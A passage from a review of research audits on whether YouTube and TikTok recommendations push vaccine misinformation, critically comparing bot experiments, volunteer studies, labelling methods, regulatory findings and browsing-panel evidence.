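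Hussein and colleagues turned each list of videos into a score. A video that promotes misinformation counts as +1, one that debunks it as −1, and a neutral or unrelated one as 0. For recommendations, the score is the average. For search results, it gives more weight to videos near the top:

score = [x₁ × n + x₂ × (n − 1) + … + xₙ × 1] ÷ [n(n + 1)/2]

Here x₁ is the value of the top video and n is the number of results. Suppose nine of ten results debunk misinformation and one promotes it. If the video promoting misinformation is first, the score is (10 − 45)/55, or −0.64. If it is last, the score is −0.96.

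In new accounts, age, gender and location made no detectable difference to the misinformation in search results, but viewing history did change recommendations. Accounts that had played September 11 or chemtrail conspiracy videos were recommended more of them. But accounts that had played anti-vaccine videos got more debunking videos in the sidebar (the list beside a playing video) than accounts that had played neutral or debunking ones. Hussein and colleagues attribute this to YouTube's effort to recommend less anti-vaccine content, which is plausible, since the company had come under heavy pressure over vaccines that spring.

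They also report a filter bubble in vaccine searches, where accounts with an anti-vaccine history got more anti-vaccine results. The evidence for this is thin. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.04) and disappeared when they used the score that accounts for rank. They also ran the test on five topics, and even if history had no effect on search, there would be a nearly one in four chance of at least one significant result in five such tests.

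Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *It is just a flu*, ran their main experiments in December 2020. To find out how many videos an account must watch before YouTube personalizes its recommendations, they had a new account play pseudoscientific COVID-19 videos one at a time and checked the recommendations beside a fixed reference video after each one. After 22 videos, no new recommendations appeared, and they took this as a sign that personalization had set in. They then built histories of 100 videos for three accounts, one devoted to science, one to pseudoscience and one to both. For comparison, they used a browser that was not signed in and YouTube's API.

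In searches for anti-vaccination topics, 18% of the distinct videos shown to the pseudoscience account were pseudoscientific, compared with 10% for the science account and 15% for the browser with no account. The pseudoscience account's share was nearly double the science account's but only three percentage points higher than the share with no account. Most of the gap between the two accounts came from the science history lowering the share.

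To test recommendations, the bots picked a random video from the search results, then a random one of its top ten recommendations, and so on for five steps. On these walks from anti-vaccination searches, 3.6% of the distinct videos were pseudoscientific for the pseudoscience account and 0.7% for the browser with no account, a fivefold difference but fewer than three extra videos in 100. The results for vaccines were much the same when the walks were repeated in April and May 2021. Searches about COVID-19 itself returned no pseudoscience for any account, and on walks from those searches, between 0.7% and 2.1% of the videos were pseudoscientific. Papadamou and colleagues take this as a sign that YouTube's special measures for the pandemic were partly working.

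Tomlein and colleagues repeated part of Hussein's design in March 2021 and added a step. After their bots had played 40 anti-vaccine videos, up to 30 minutes of each, they played 40 that debunk claims about vaccines. An extended version of the study, *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, adds results for the homepage. For vaccines, the bots recorded the following:

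| | At the start | After 40 anti-vaccine videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidebar: promoting misinformation | 2% | 13% | 0% |
| Sidebar: debunking | 12% | 9% | 37% |
| Homepage: promoting misinformation | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Homepage: debunking | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| Search score (−1 to +1) | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.68 |

Watching anti-vaccine videos raises their share of YouTube's recommendations, and on the homepage, that share rose tenfold. But even after as much as 20 hours of such videos, only about one recommendation in ten promoted misinformation. Search results did not get worse.

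The recovery is less certain in the sidebar than on the homepage. Sidebar recommendations depend on the video that is playing as well as on the watch history. The bots were playing debunking videos at the end of the experiment, so the sidebar's fall from 13% to 0% combines the effects of the new history and the new video. The homepage has no video playing, so its fall from 10% to 1% is better evidence that the history was responsible. It is unclear how often this recovery happens in real life, since someone who has just watched 40 anti-vaccine videos is unlikely to watch 40 rebuttals.

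### Volunteers hunting for an anti-vaccine video

Ng and colleagues ran their audit as a game. They recruited 33 people from a World Health Organization (WHO) training course and the wider United Nations system, starting in December 2021, and 80 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, in 2022. Each player opened the same 38-second WHO video about the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines, then kept clicking the recommendation that seemed most likely to contain anti-vaccine or vaccine-hesitant content until they found some. They saved a copy of each of the first five pages, and each copy included at least 20 recommendations.

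Within five clicks, 29 of the 33 WHO and UN participants and 64 of the 80 American workers had failed to find an anti-vaccine video. Ng and colleagues trained software to sort the recommendations by stance. By its classification, the average share of anti-vaccine videos was below 6% at every step, while the share of pro-vaccine videos rose from 22.5% to about 40% among the WHO and UN group.

The two results are a little hard to reconcile. If 5% of recommendations had been anti-vaccine, a page of 20 would have contained one on average, and five pages would have contained five, so people looking for them should usually have succeeded. Either the true share was lower, the videos were concentrated on a few participants' pages, or participants did not recognise what they saw. Many told the researchers they were unsure whether a video counted.

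Ng and colleagues also ran 40 crawls through the API and 40 in a browser with no history, following the top recommendation each time for ten steps. By the end, about 90% of the recommended videos had nothing to do with vaccines. Many were long, popular videos, including some on other health topics, such as seizures or vitamins. Ng and colleagues call this a "blockbuster" strategy, as opposed to a rabbit hole, and conclude that researchers should not use the API or a browser with no history in place of real users. They acknowledge, though, that part of the difference between the crawls and the volunteers' results must come from the task, because only the volunteers were trying to stay on vaccines.

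The study is good evidence that in 2022 an English-speaking viewer who began with an official vaccine video was unlikely to reach anti-vaccine content through recommendations. It has little bearing on a viewer who began somewhere else, because every trail started from the same WHO video.

### Searching from two countries

These audits looked mainly at the United States. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (Jung, Juneja and Mitra, 2024) compared it with South Africa over ten days in January and February 2023. Twelve bots searched from three cities in each country, working in pairs that did the same things at the same time so that the researchers could measure noise. The bots used 48 English queries about COVID-19 and sorted the results by relevance (YouTube's default), upload date, view count and rating. They collected 915,440 results.

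Of the top-ten results, 31.55% supported COVID-19 misinformation, but that figure partly reflects how the bots searched. Jung and colleagues drew many of the queries from the tags on misleading videos and from fact-checkers' lists, so the bots searched for terms like "plandemic" and "bill gates vaccine chip". The figure also combines all four sort orders, most of which people rarely use. On the score from −1 to +1, results in the default order leaned against misinformation in both countries (−0.26 in the United States and −0.21 in South Africa), while sorting by rating or upload date tilted them toward it. Results for queries on claims about the contents of vaccines leaned against misinformation in both countries under every sort order.

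South African bots got worse results than American ones in the default order. Jung and colleagues call this a large effect, and it was large in the sense that every reading from South Africa was higher than every reading from the United States. But the gap was only 0.05, roughly the change in a top-ten list's score when a misleading video replaces a neutral one in eighth place. The finding that newly uploaded videos lean toward misinformation may matter more, because it suggests that people keep uploading misleading videos and that YouTube's default order ranks many of them lower.

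### Reading elsewhere on the web

Google can also track people's browsing on other websites through services that site owners install, such as Google Analytics. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, tested whether this affects YouTube's recommendations. Their signed-out bots played one sports video on YouTube and recorded the homepage. One group then read 20 articles that the fact-checking website PolitiFact had marked as misinformation, returned to YouTube and recorded the homepage again, and repeated this daily for five days. Some bots used Google Chrome, which allowed tracking, and others used Brave, which blocks it.

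Chouaki and colleagues measured how closely the text of each recommended video resembled known false claims, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In preliminary results from 100 bots, the resemblance rose by only 0.0134 in Chrome after the bots had read the articles, and it did not rise in Brave. One would expect this difference between browsers if tracking were responsible. However, a video that debunks the claim that vaccines cause autism uses nearly the same words as one that makes it, so the two would score about the same. The shift may therefore reflect more videos about disputed claims and not more misinformation. The articles also covered many subjects besides health.

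### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different parts of YouTube. Papadamou and colleagues found more pseudoscience in search results than in recommendations, while Tomlein and colleagues found a bubble in recommendations and none in search. Both can be right, because Papadamou's team compared the amount in each place and Tomlein's team compared the changes after a bot had built up a history. A search for "anti-vaccination" will return some anti-vaccine videos, whoever is asking. Recommendations start with fewer but respond more to what the account has played. After a few clicks, most recommended videos have nothing to do with vaccines, which keeps the percentage of anti-vaccine videos down.

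Whether a study uses signed-in accounts also affects what it can find. Hussein's and Tomlein's bots used Google accounts with a history, so they could detect whether recommendations responded to it. Tang's crawl could not, and Tang and colleagues describe it as a baseline that leaves out viewers' preferences. Papadamou and colleagues found no significant difference between recommendations from the API and from a browser with no account, which suggests that neither adapts to individual viewers. Both may still differ from what an ordinary signed-in user gets.

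The studies' dates also explain some of the difference in their findings. Tomlein and colleagues used many of the same starting videos and the same scoring as Hussein and colleagues, so their results from March 2021 can be compared with those from mid-2019. Among the first six sidebar videos offered to accounts with an anti-vaccine history, the share that debunked misinformation fell from 29% to 9%, while the share that promoted it rose from 1% to 8%. In the "Up Next" position, the debunking share fell from 77% to 19%. The protective pattern that Hussein and colleagues found for vaccines had largely vanished within two years, despite YouTube's promises.

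This doesn't show that YouTube had changed its software. Tomlein and colleagues suspect that new videos were mostly responsible, since by March 2021 COVID-19 vaccination was in the news every day and much of the new material was neutral. Their bots also played 40 videos, compared with 20 for Hussein's, and the longer viewing history may have had a stronger effect. The two teams also labelled videos slightly differently. When Tomlein and colleagues relabelled Hussein's starting videos, their agreement with the original labels was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with one another was 0.82.

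YouTube banned false claims about all approved vaccines in September 2021, after the bot audits and before Ng's volunteers began to click. Ng's low figures may therefore partly reflect the removal of videos and the choice of a WHO video as the starting point, as well as the ranking of the videos that remained. The study cannot separate these effects. None of the vaccine audits described here ran later than February 2023, so they did not test the looser rules YouTube has adopted since. Some of the older designs would also no longer work. In 2020, Papadamou and colleagues could collect 30 homepage videos from a browser with no account, but Chouaki and colleagues found that YouTube now shows new visitors no homepage recommendations until they have watched something.

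Labelling may be the least visible source of disagreement between studies. Papadamou and colleagues asked 992 online workers to sort videos into science, pseudoscience and irrelevant, and their agreement was only 0.14 on the same kind of scale. Dropping the videos on which all three labellers disagreed raised it to 0.24. The study's definition of pseudoscience was also much wider than opposition to vaccines, with astrology and meditation among its examples. Ng and colleagues used the broadest definition of vaccine opposition, which included videos in favour of "vaccine choice", while Tomlein and colleagues counted a video only if it promoted misinformation. A video of a mother who says she wants more time to decide could count in Ng's study but not in Tomlein's.

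Using software to label videos makes the problem worse when anti-vaccine videos are rare. A program that mislabels 5% of harmless videos as anti-vaccine will report 5% on a list that contains none. The program that Ng and colleagues used was right about 72% of the time on a test set of only 37 videos, so their figure of "below 6%" could be too high or too low. Papadamou and colleagues took more care over false alarms, because one of them checked every video that their software had marked as pseudoscience. They also checked a sample of the videos it had passed and found about 2% mislabeled. That error rate is low, but the shares they reported for recommendations around vaccines were between 0.7% and 3.6%, so the missed videos could change them substantially.

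Sorting videos by whether they concern vaccines can be hard. In Ng's study, one of the videos that YouTube recommended most often to the American workers, among those the software had marked as irrelevant to vaccines, was about excess deaths and athletes who die suddenly of heart disease. At the time, opponents of COVID-19 vaccination were drawing attention to sudden deaths among athletes. The video's title does not mention vaccines, but a person who watched it might have labelled it differently.

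## What TikTok recommends to accounts interested in vaccines

TikTok's For You feed plays the next video without the user choosing it, so some researchers think the recommender's influence is easier to isolate there than on YouTube. The most complete TikTok audit that covered vaccines found that accounts with a history of vaccine-hesitant videos were shown almost no further videos about vaccines, but its design makes it hard to tell why.

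### Choosing by swiping

After a video starts, a TikTok viewer can watch it to the end, swipe it away, like it, follow its creator or mark it "Not Interested". *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "indirect" agency, in contrast to the "direct" agency of a YouTube viewer who decides what to click next. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, called the feed a "uniquely clean setting" for separating the algorithm's influence from users' self-selection, as Dolan (2026) reported in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*.

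TikTok's recommender picks nearly every video in the feed, but it learns from what the viewer has watched and skipped, so the viewer's taste still affects what she sees.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, measured how much TikTok's feed adapts to a user's interests. They ran bots on the phone app and assigned each one cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each bot searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. Cooking made up 44.5% of the cooking bot's feed, compared with 8.5% for a bot that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%.

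Kaplan and colleagues then cloned the accounts by copying one account's viewing record and sending it to TikTok's servers under the names of new accounts. Comparing clones is unusually close to observing the same viewer twice, although the viewer is a bot. In a test with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feeds of clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not Interested", about the same as for an account with no interests. In all five runs, accounts that had skipped 200 videos and then went back to watching cooking got significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping.

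Self-selection still affects what people see on a feed that responds this strongly to swipes. Audits avoid it because researchers decide what each bot likes, on both TikTok and YouTube. Auditing TikTok requires one fewer guess, though, because a bot there doesn't have to pick from a list of suggestions, only decide how long to watch and whether to react.

### Sixty-eight accounts

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 bot accounts that posed as Americans aged 18 to 24. Sixty-four ran in September 2025, split evenly among vaccines, climate change, the flat earth and US politics, and between the two sides of each topic. The other four, which followed both sides of US politics, ran in January 2026.

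The researchers first gave each account a history. Hesitant accounts searched TikTok for phrases such as "do not get vaccinated", and favourable accounts searched for phrases such as "why vaccines are safe and effective". Each account watched 25 videos from its own side in full, and liked and bookmarked them. Half of the 64 accounts also watched 25 cooking videos at the start, to give them a neutral interest. After a day's pause, each account opened the For You feed for up to about an hour a day over 15 days. During that time, all 64 watched, liked and bookmarked any cooking video the feed offered.

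A language model, GPT-4.1, classified each video's topic and stance from its description, its author's name, the on-screen text and a transcript of the audio. The bot watched videos that matched the account's side or were about cooking, and skipped the rest after a second or two.

On a test set, the model identified vaccine videos with 95% accuracy and their stance with 90% accuracy. The stance figure comes from only 50 videos, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between 79% and 96%. Pecher and colleagues found the test videos by searching for clear examples of each side, and the model's stance errors came from videos with mixed messages. It would probably do worse on a video of a mother who says she wants more time to decide. The model also had instructions to label a video as opposed only if it had an anti-vaccination sentiment or claimed that vaccines are dangerous for everyone or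 don't work, which leaves out much ordinary hesitancy.

In the accounts that began with both interests, videos of interest soon reached about 70% of the feed, nearly all of them about cooking. A second round of 25 videos on the contested topic, three days in, had little effect. The accounts that began with the contested topic alone differed greatly by topic:

| Topic | On-topic videos in the feeds of 8 accounts | Popularity of the topic's ten main hashtags |
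|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 31.1 million |
| Flat earth | 735 | 0.6 million |
| Vaccines | 126 | 22.3 million |
| Climate change | 6 | 1.2 million |

An appendix gives lower counts, including 121 for vaccines and 3,010 for US politics, but the gap is enormous either way.

The four accounts that began with hesitant videos saw about two vaccine videos each in 15 days. The four that began with pro-vaccine videos saw about 30 each, a figure calculated by subtraction. These accounts also saw more hesitant videos than the hesitant accounts did. These results don't look like a rabbit hole, or even a filter bubble, around vaccine hesitancy.

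### How far the cooking videos show suppression

Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppressed vaccines as a topic. The instruction to watch cooking videos makes this hard to establish.

Cooking is common on TikTok and made up 17 of the 200 videos shown to Kaplan's indifferent account. Suppose two in 200 videos are about vaccines, one in favor and one against. On its first day, a hesitant bot that scrolls through 200 videos would watch, like and bookmark 17 cooking videos and one vaccine video. After two days, its cooking videos would outnumber the 25 vaccine videos it started with. A recommender that treated every topic alike would then favor cooking, and vaccine videos would fade from the feed even if TikTok did not suppress them.

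The results for US politics suggest that cooking isn't the whole explanation. The political accounts had the same instruction, yet politics soon filled most of their feeds and cooking stayed at about a quarter. Political videos may have been plentiful that month, giving those bots something to watch from the start. Rarity isn't the whole explanation either, because betting was nearly absent from the feeds of accounts with no set preference, yet it grew to fill almost half the feeds of Kaplan's betting bots. But those bots skipped everything else, so no other interest competed with betting.

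To rule out popularity as an explanation, Pecher and colleagues note that hashtags about vaccines are nearly as popular as those about US politics. But hashtag totals can include videos from years ago, so they are weak evidence of how many vaccine videos people were posting in September 2025. The flat-earth accounts saw almost six times as many on-topic videos as the vaccine accounts, which counts against the idea that TikTok suppresses whatever is false.

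A more likely reason for part of the result is TikTok's rules, which allow some health misinformation on the platform but exclude it from the For You feed. The hesitant accounts found 25 suitable videos in a day of searching, then saw about two vaccine videos in 15 days of scrolling. So hesitant videos existed but rarely reached the feed. The rules don't explain why accounts interested in pro-vaccine videos also saw few of them.

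Repeating the audit with accounts that start with hesitant videos and then skip everything else, including cooking, would help. Until someone does, the study is decent evidence that a new American account with hesitant interests did not get a stream of anti-vaccine videos in September 2025, but much weaker evidence that TikTok was limiting videos on the subject.

Cooking videos made up more than half of the vaccine accounts' feeds only toward the end of the audit. Over the whole period, the accounts were shown 510 cooking videos, 121 about vaccines and 9,372 about neither (figures from the appendix). The early days dominate these totals, probably because the bots got through far more videos in an hour while they were skipping most of them. For much of the audit, TikTok was showing these accounts videos that they skipped.

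### Abortion videos, from posting to viewing

A feed can also look one-sided because people post mostly one side. *Majority Rules* (Matsumoto, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) compared TikTok users' beliefs about abortion with the abortion videos posted and watched there. In a survey from around the same time, about 34.5% of TikTok users called themselves pro-life. Only 3.2% of the abortion videos were pro-life, and they received 3.0% of the views.

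Pro-life videos' share of views almost equals their share of videos, so on average TikTok neither amplified nor dampened them relative to the supply. They were about eleven times rarer than pro-life opinions among users, and nearly all of that gap was already present in the supply. The shares of videos and views differed more for the war between Israel and Hamas, where pro-Israel videos made up 8.4% of the supply and 12.0% of the views, although 53.7% of users took that side.

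Matsumoto and colleagues also surveyed users about their feeds. Pro-choice users tended to report seeing videos they agreed with, while pro-life users were more likely to report seeing mostly videos they disagreed with, or fewer videos about abortion. Pecher's audit found a similar pattern for hesitant accounts. A shortage of videos that match these users' views could explain both results. Earlier recommendations may have contributed to that shortage, since creators tend to make more of what finds an audience.

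### Searching for health advice

People who search TikTok state what they want, and the results can be much worse than the feed. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had 30 new accounts search for information about breast cancer over a week in May 2026. Every account had the profile of a 45-year-old woman with moderate health literacy, and the accounts differed only in their search terms. Some used clinical terms such as "core needle biopsy breast", some looked for patients' stories, and the rest looked for alternative medicine or expressed distrust of doctors, as in "avoid biopsy breast lump".

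Among the results about cancer, 54% of those for alternative-medicine searches contained possible misinformation, compared with 6% to 7% for clinical searches and 3% to 4% for patients' stories. For the query "natural ways to reduce breast lump", 87 of 94 relevant results contained possible misinformation.

The gap between 54% and 6% is too big to be explained by labelling errors, but such errors might explain the 6%. An AI model labelled each video from a single screenshot. On 50 videos that people had also labelled, it wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 harmless ones (nearly 10%). The low rate for patients' stories suggests it made fewer false alarms in practice, but false alarms could still account for much of the misinformation in the clinical results.

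Most of this difference seems to reflect what people searched for, since someone who searches for herbal remedies gets videos about herbal remedies. The ranking may have added a little, because for women who had noticed a symptom and searched for alternative medicine, misinformation made up 63.8% of the top five results and 48.9% of those from position 11 to 25. The audit did not measure how many better videos on the same subject TikTok could have shown instead. It also concerned cancer, and a search about vaccines might give different results.

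### Mirror-image accounts in the 2024 election

The largest of these audits concerned politics, but its method could be adapted to vaccines. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used 21 new accounts a week from April to November 2024, on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts watched up to 400 videos from one party's channels, for a minute each, and then spent six days on the For You feed. A few skipped the partisan videos as neutral controls.

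Ibrahim and colleagues had every bot watch ten seconds of every video on its feed, whatever the subject, so after the first day the bots gave TikTok no deliberate hints about their politics. Pecher's bots, by contrast, kept rewarding the videos they were programmed to favor. Ibrahim's team paired each Democratic bot with a Republican bot from the same state and week, and compared the same number of recommendations from each. Of 567 runs, 323 were usable.

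*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* found that Republican accounts got about 11.5% more videos from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more videos from the other side than Republican accounts did, and these were mostly attacks on Democrats. Likes, comments, shares and follower counts did not explain the imbalance in any of 48 models, but the study could not rule out the supply of videos as a cause. Its Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators, and its Democratic ones to officeholders.

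Pairing accounts in this way shows whether a recommender treats two sides differently, which is a narrower question than whether it amplifies either. Equal treatment would also be an odd standard for vaccine content, since TikTok's rules are meant to limit false claims.

Pecher and colleagues got a contrasting result from four accounts they ran in January 2026. The accounts had watched equal numbers of videos from both sides of US politics, yet roughly 85% to 90% of the political videos in their feeds leaned left. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the country at the time may explain this. TikTok's audience and software had also changed between the two studies, the studies used different methods, and four accounts is a very small sample.

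### How well TikTok audits reproduce

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues spent about nine months of working time trying to repeat earlier TikTok audits, more than three years after the main one. One earlier team's published code lacked essential parts, and another's was no longer available. By then, advertisements made up about a quarter of the videos, and TikTok banned some of their bots.

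Following a creator influenced the feed most in the earlier audits, but watch time mattered most in early 2025. The hashtags in the feeds of two bots that did the same things overlapped by only 10%, compared with 35% in the main earlier study, so a single account's feed is even less informative than it used to be.

Location can also look either decisive or fairly minor, depending on how the overlap between feeds is measured. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, accounts in the United States overlapped by 25% to 38%, while most accounts based abroad overlapped with them about a tenth as much. On a looser measure of the same feeds, the figures were 80% to 90% for the US accounts and about 65% for those abroad.

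When Mosnar and colleagues requested the data that TikTok held on their bots, the viewing history was almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected. The bots in Pecher's vaccine audit also used the website. If TikTok ignored their likes, it had less information about their interests than the researchers intended, and the 25 vaccine videos at the start may have had less effect on its recommendations. Accounts interested in politics still got plenty of political videos, so watching alone was evidently enough to influence recommendations on some topics.

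The vaccine accounts also ran four months before TikTok's American service changed hands.

### A rabbit hole in a small test

*The Convergence of Anti-Vaccine Content and Alt-Right Extremism* (2026), a small TikTok case study, reports that watching anti-vaccine videos quickly led to many recommendations of alt-right videos. Pecher and colleagues' findings do not necessarily contradict this, because their method could not have detected such a drift. Their language model sorted the vaccine accounts' videos into only three categories (vaccines, cooking and other), so an alt-right video would have counted as "other", along with sport and dance. Some of the 9,372 videos about neither vaccines nor cooking could have been alt-right.

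A person also behaves differently from a bot that skips everything off its topic. If someone watching anti-vaccine videos lingers on an angry political clip, TikTok can base its next recommendation on that choice as well as on the vaccine videos. A case study this small cannot separate these two influences, or show how much alt-right material an account with another interest would have seen that week. It does raise the possibility, which the larger audit did not address, that vaccine videos may lead to other subjects more readily than to more vaccine videos. Anyone with the videos Pecher's bots encountered could check this by relabelling those marked "other".

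### The European Commission's finding

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's "For You" feed broke the Digital Services Act (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission is concerned about repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. The announcement does not mention vaccines or claim that the feed changes or polarizes anyone's opinions.

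The Commission uses "rabbit hole" to describe a feed that offers more of whatever a user interacts with, which is closer to a filter bubble. According to the Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the system treats repeated watching or liking as "positive signs of interest". Kaplan's experiments support that description. TikTok disputes the Commission's preliminary finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

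The legal case does not depend on whether TikTok amplifies users' interests or reflects them. The Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their recommenders create, and the Commission believes TikTok did neither adequately. TikTok could be in breach if repeatedly showing a user sad videos harmed her, even if she might have looked for the same videos on her own.

TikTok does try to break up such sequences. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes "dispersion models" that avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that are allowed but may become harmful through repetition. TikTok doesn't state in its risk report how much repetition it tolerates, and it supports its risk rating with figures on removed videos, although dispersion applies to videos that stay up. If TikTok also spread out vaccine videos this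 way, an audit like Pecher's would find few of them even in the feed of an account that showed interest in them. This is a guess, because Isola discusses the measure only in connection with users' well-being. TikTok could settle the question by publishing which themes the measure covers.

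## What people watch

Audit bots watch whatever researchers program them to watch. Researchers need records of real viewing to learn how many people have a viewing history like a bot's and how people respond to recommendations. They collect these records mainly through browsing panels, browser extensions and data donation.

### How researchers record viewing

In a browsing panel, people let a company log the address of every page they open, usually for a reward. The address of a YouTube page identifies the video, so researchers can look up its title and channel later. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used a panel run by the audience-measurement company Nielsen, covering 309,813 Americans who used YouTube on a desktop computer at some point between 2016 and 2019. A panel this large can reveal habits that only one person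 in a thousand has, but the log leaves out viewing on phones and recommendations that the viewer ignored.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded recommendations too, using an extension that participants added to Chrome or Firefox on their computers. Each time a participant opened a YouTube video, the extension saved the page, including the recommendations and the button that shows whether the viewer subscribes to the channel.

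Installing such software is more demanding than answering a survey, and many people decline. Chen and colleagues surveyed 4,000 Americans, of whom 1,181 installed the extension. In the nationally representative sample, 778 of 2,000 people (39%) installed it. The survey also included 1,000 people who had expressed strong racial or gender resentment, because the researchers expected them to watch more extreme videos. Only 97 of them (10%) installed it. Some of the others probably used a different browser. But if the people who refused watch more extreme videos than those who agreed, adjusting the sample for age and education won't correct the resulting underestimate.

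Data donation relies on people's right under European Union law to a copy of their own data. Users ask a platform for its file on them and pass it to researchers. TikTok's file lists the videos a user saw and when each one started. Because the feed plays videos one after another, the list includes those the user swiped away. It records both what the feed offered and what the user chose to keep watching.

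Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, collected 9.2 million views from 347 people this way in early 2022. The file did not include watch time, so they inferred it from the gap before the next video and treated gaps of more than 105 seconds as breaks. TikTok also leaves out uses of the "Not Interested" button, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). The donors were not representative of TikTok's users. The researchers advertised to Americans, but slightly more than half of the donors came from Africa, perhaps because the $5 to $20 payment was worth more there.

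With all these methods, researchers lose information about videos that are no longer available. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not look up 20% of the videos in their logs, and Zannettou and colleagues could not retrieve details for 17% of theirs. The losses probably matter more for vaccines than for most subjects, since platforms delete vaccine videos that break their rules. A researcher who counts anti-vaccine viewing a year later may miss the videos that caused concern.

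### Who reads skeptical pages about vaccines

The best panel evidence on vaccines concerns web pages. Guess, Nyhan and colleagues (2020), in *The sources and correlates of exposure to vaccine-related (mis)information online*, linked seven national surveys to the desktop browsing of 7,320 Americans between October 2016 and early 2019. They kept pages that mentioned vaccines at least three times and classified them by hand as vaccine-skeptical or not. The skeptical category also included pages that emphasized risks without opposing vaccination outright, and most pages that gave both sides.

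By their estimate, about 84% of Americans visit a page about vaccines in a year. Skeptical pages make up 7.5% of those views and reach 18.5% of people. The annual figures are extrapolations, because Guess and colleagues observed each respondent for an average of only 26.6 days at a time. In that time, 12.6% opened a page about vaccines and 1.48% opened a skeptical one. A year contains about 13.7 such periods, so the calculation for skeptical pages is:

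1 − (1 − 0.0148)^13.7 = 18.5%

This assumes that everyone has the same chance of opening a skeptical page in every period, but the chances were very unequal. At least 99% of respondents opened no more than one skeptical page, while one person opened 72. If the same people keep coming back, the true annual share is below 18.5%, and it could be as low as 1.48% if exactly the same people return each month. The 84% figure is probably too high for the same reason, though by less.

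Guess and colleagues also had survey answers from 1,250 respondents who had given their views on vaccines in 2014 or 2015. Among the third with the least favourable attitudes, more than 18% of vaccine page views went to skeptical pages, compared with 2% among the most favourable third. But the share of people who opened any skeptical page was almost the same in both groups (0.77% and 0.89%). The clearer difference was that nearly 19% of the most favourable third opened a non-skeptical page about vaccines, compared with 8% of the least favourable. So people with doubts differed mainly in reading less about vaccines from sources that support them. Guess and colleagues could not tell whether people with doubts were avoiding such pages or people with favourable views were seeking them out.

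The figures for skeptical pages are also fragile. Each third contained roughly 400 people, so 0.77% is about three of them.

To trace how people reached these pages, Guess and colleagues checked whether they had visited Google, a webmail service or Facebook in the previous 30 seconds, among the last three pages opened:

| Page visited | After Google | After webmail | After Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
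| Vaccine-skeptical | 6.3% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Other pages about vaccines | 11.2% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Pages on other subjects | 3.1% | 9.9% | 3.5% |

People who came from Google were more likely to land on a page that supported vaccines or was neutral. Visits to skeptical pages followed email or Facebook more often than visits to other vaccine pages did. But visits to pages on unrelated subjects followed email even more often, so email doesn't look like a route specific to vaccine skepticism. Google, email and Facebook together account for at most a fifth of visits to skeptical pages. The rest came some other way, such as from a bookmark, another search engine or a link on a similar site.

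The study can't show what people saw inside Facebook, or on phones, where the available records named the site but not the page. It also measured reading much better than viewing, because it relied on the text of pages. A YouTube testimonial in which a mother talks about vaccines would not count unless the text around it mentioned them often enough.

A newer study, *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited* (Lyons, King and colleagues, 2026), included YouTube but covered health in general. It linked 1,059 American adults' survey answers to their browsing. In four weeks, 13% of them visited a low-credibility health site, and those visits made up 3% of their health browsing, as MedBound Times' *Online Exposure to Medical Misinformation Concentrated Among Older Adults* reported. The top 10% of participants accounted for more than three-quarters of the visits. People who believed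 inaccurate health claims were more likely to come across such content, according to HealthDay's *Exposure to low credibility health content limited but increases with age*.

Low-credibility videos made up about 10% of health viewing on YouTube, a larger share than low-credibility sites had of health browsing on the web, according to a summary of *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited*. The gap may partly reflect the method, because the researchers rated websites as a whole but YouTube videos one by one. According to the summary, people mostly reached the low-credibility sites from other such sites, not from search engines or social media, as regular readers would.

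### Political videos on YouTube

The two main panel studies of YouTube concern politics, so they apply to vaccines only by analogy. Hosseinmardi and colleagues labelled 974 political channels and grouped their viewers by what they mostly watched. The far-right group made up about 0.05% of users in a typical month, but far-right videos' share of all time spent on YouTube rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. The researchers tested in three ways whether recommendations were responsible.

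In a comparison of viewing on YouTube with browsing elsewhere, members of the far-right audience were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right news sites, so their interest in far-right content extended to sites where YouTube's software doesn't choose what they see.

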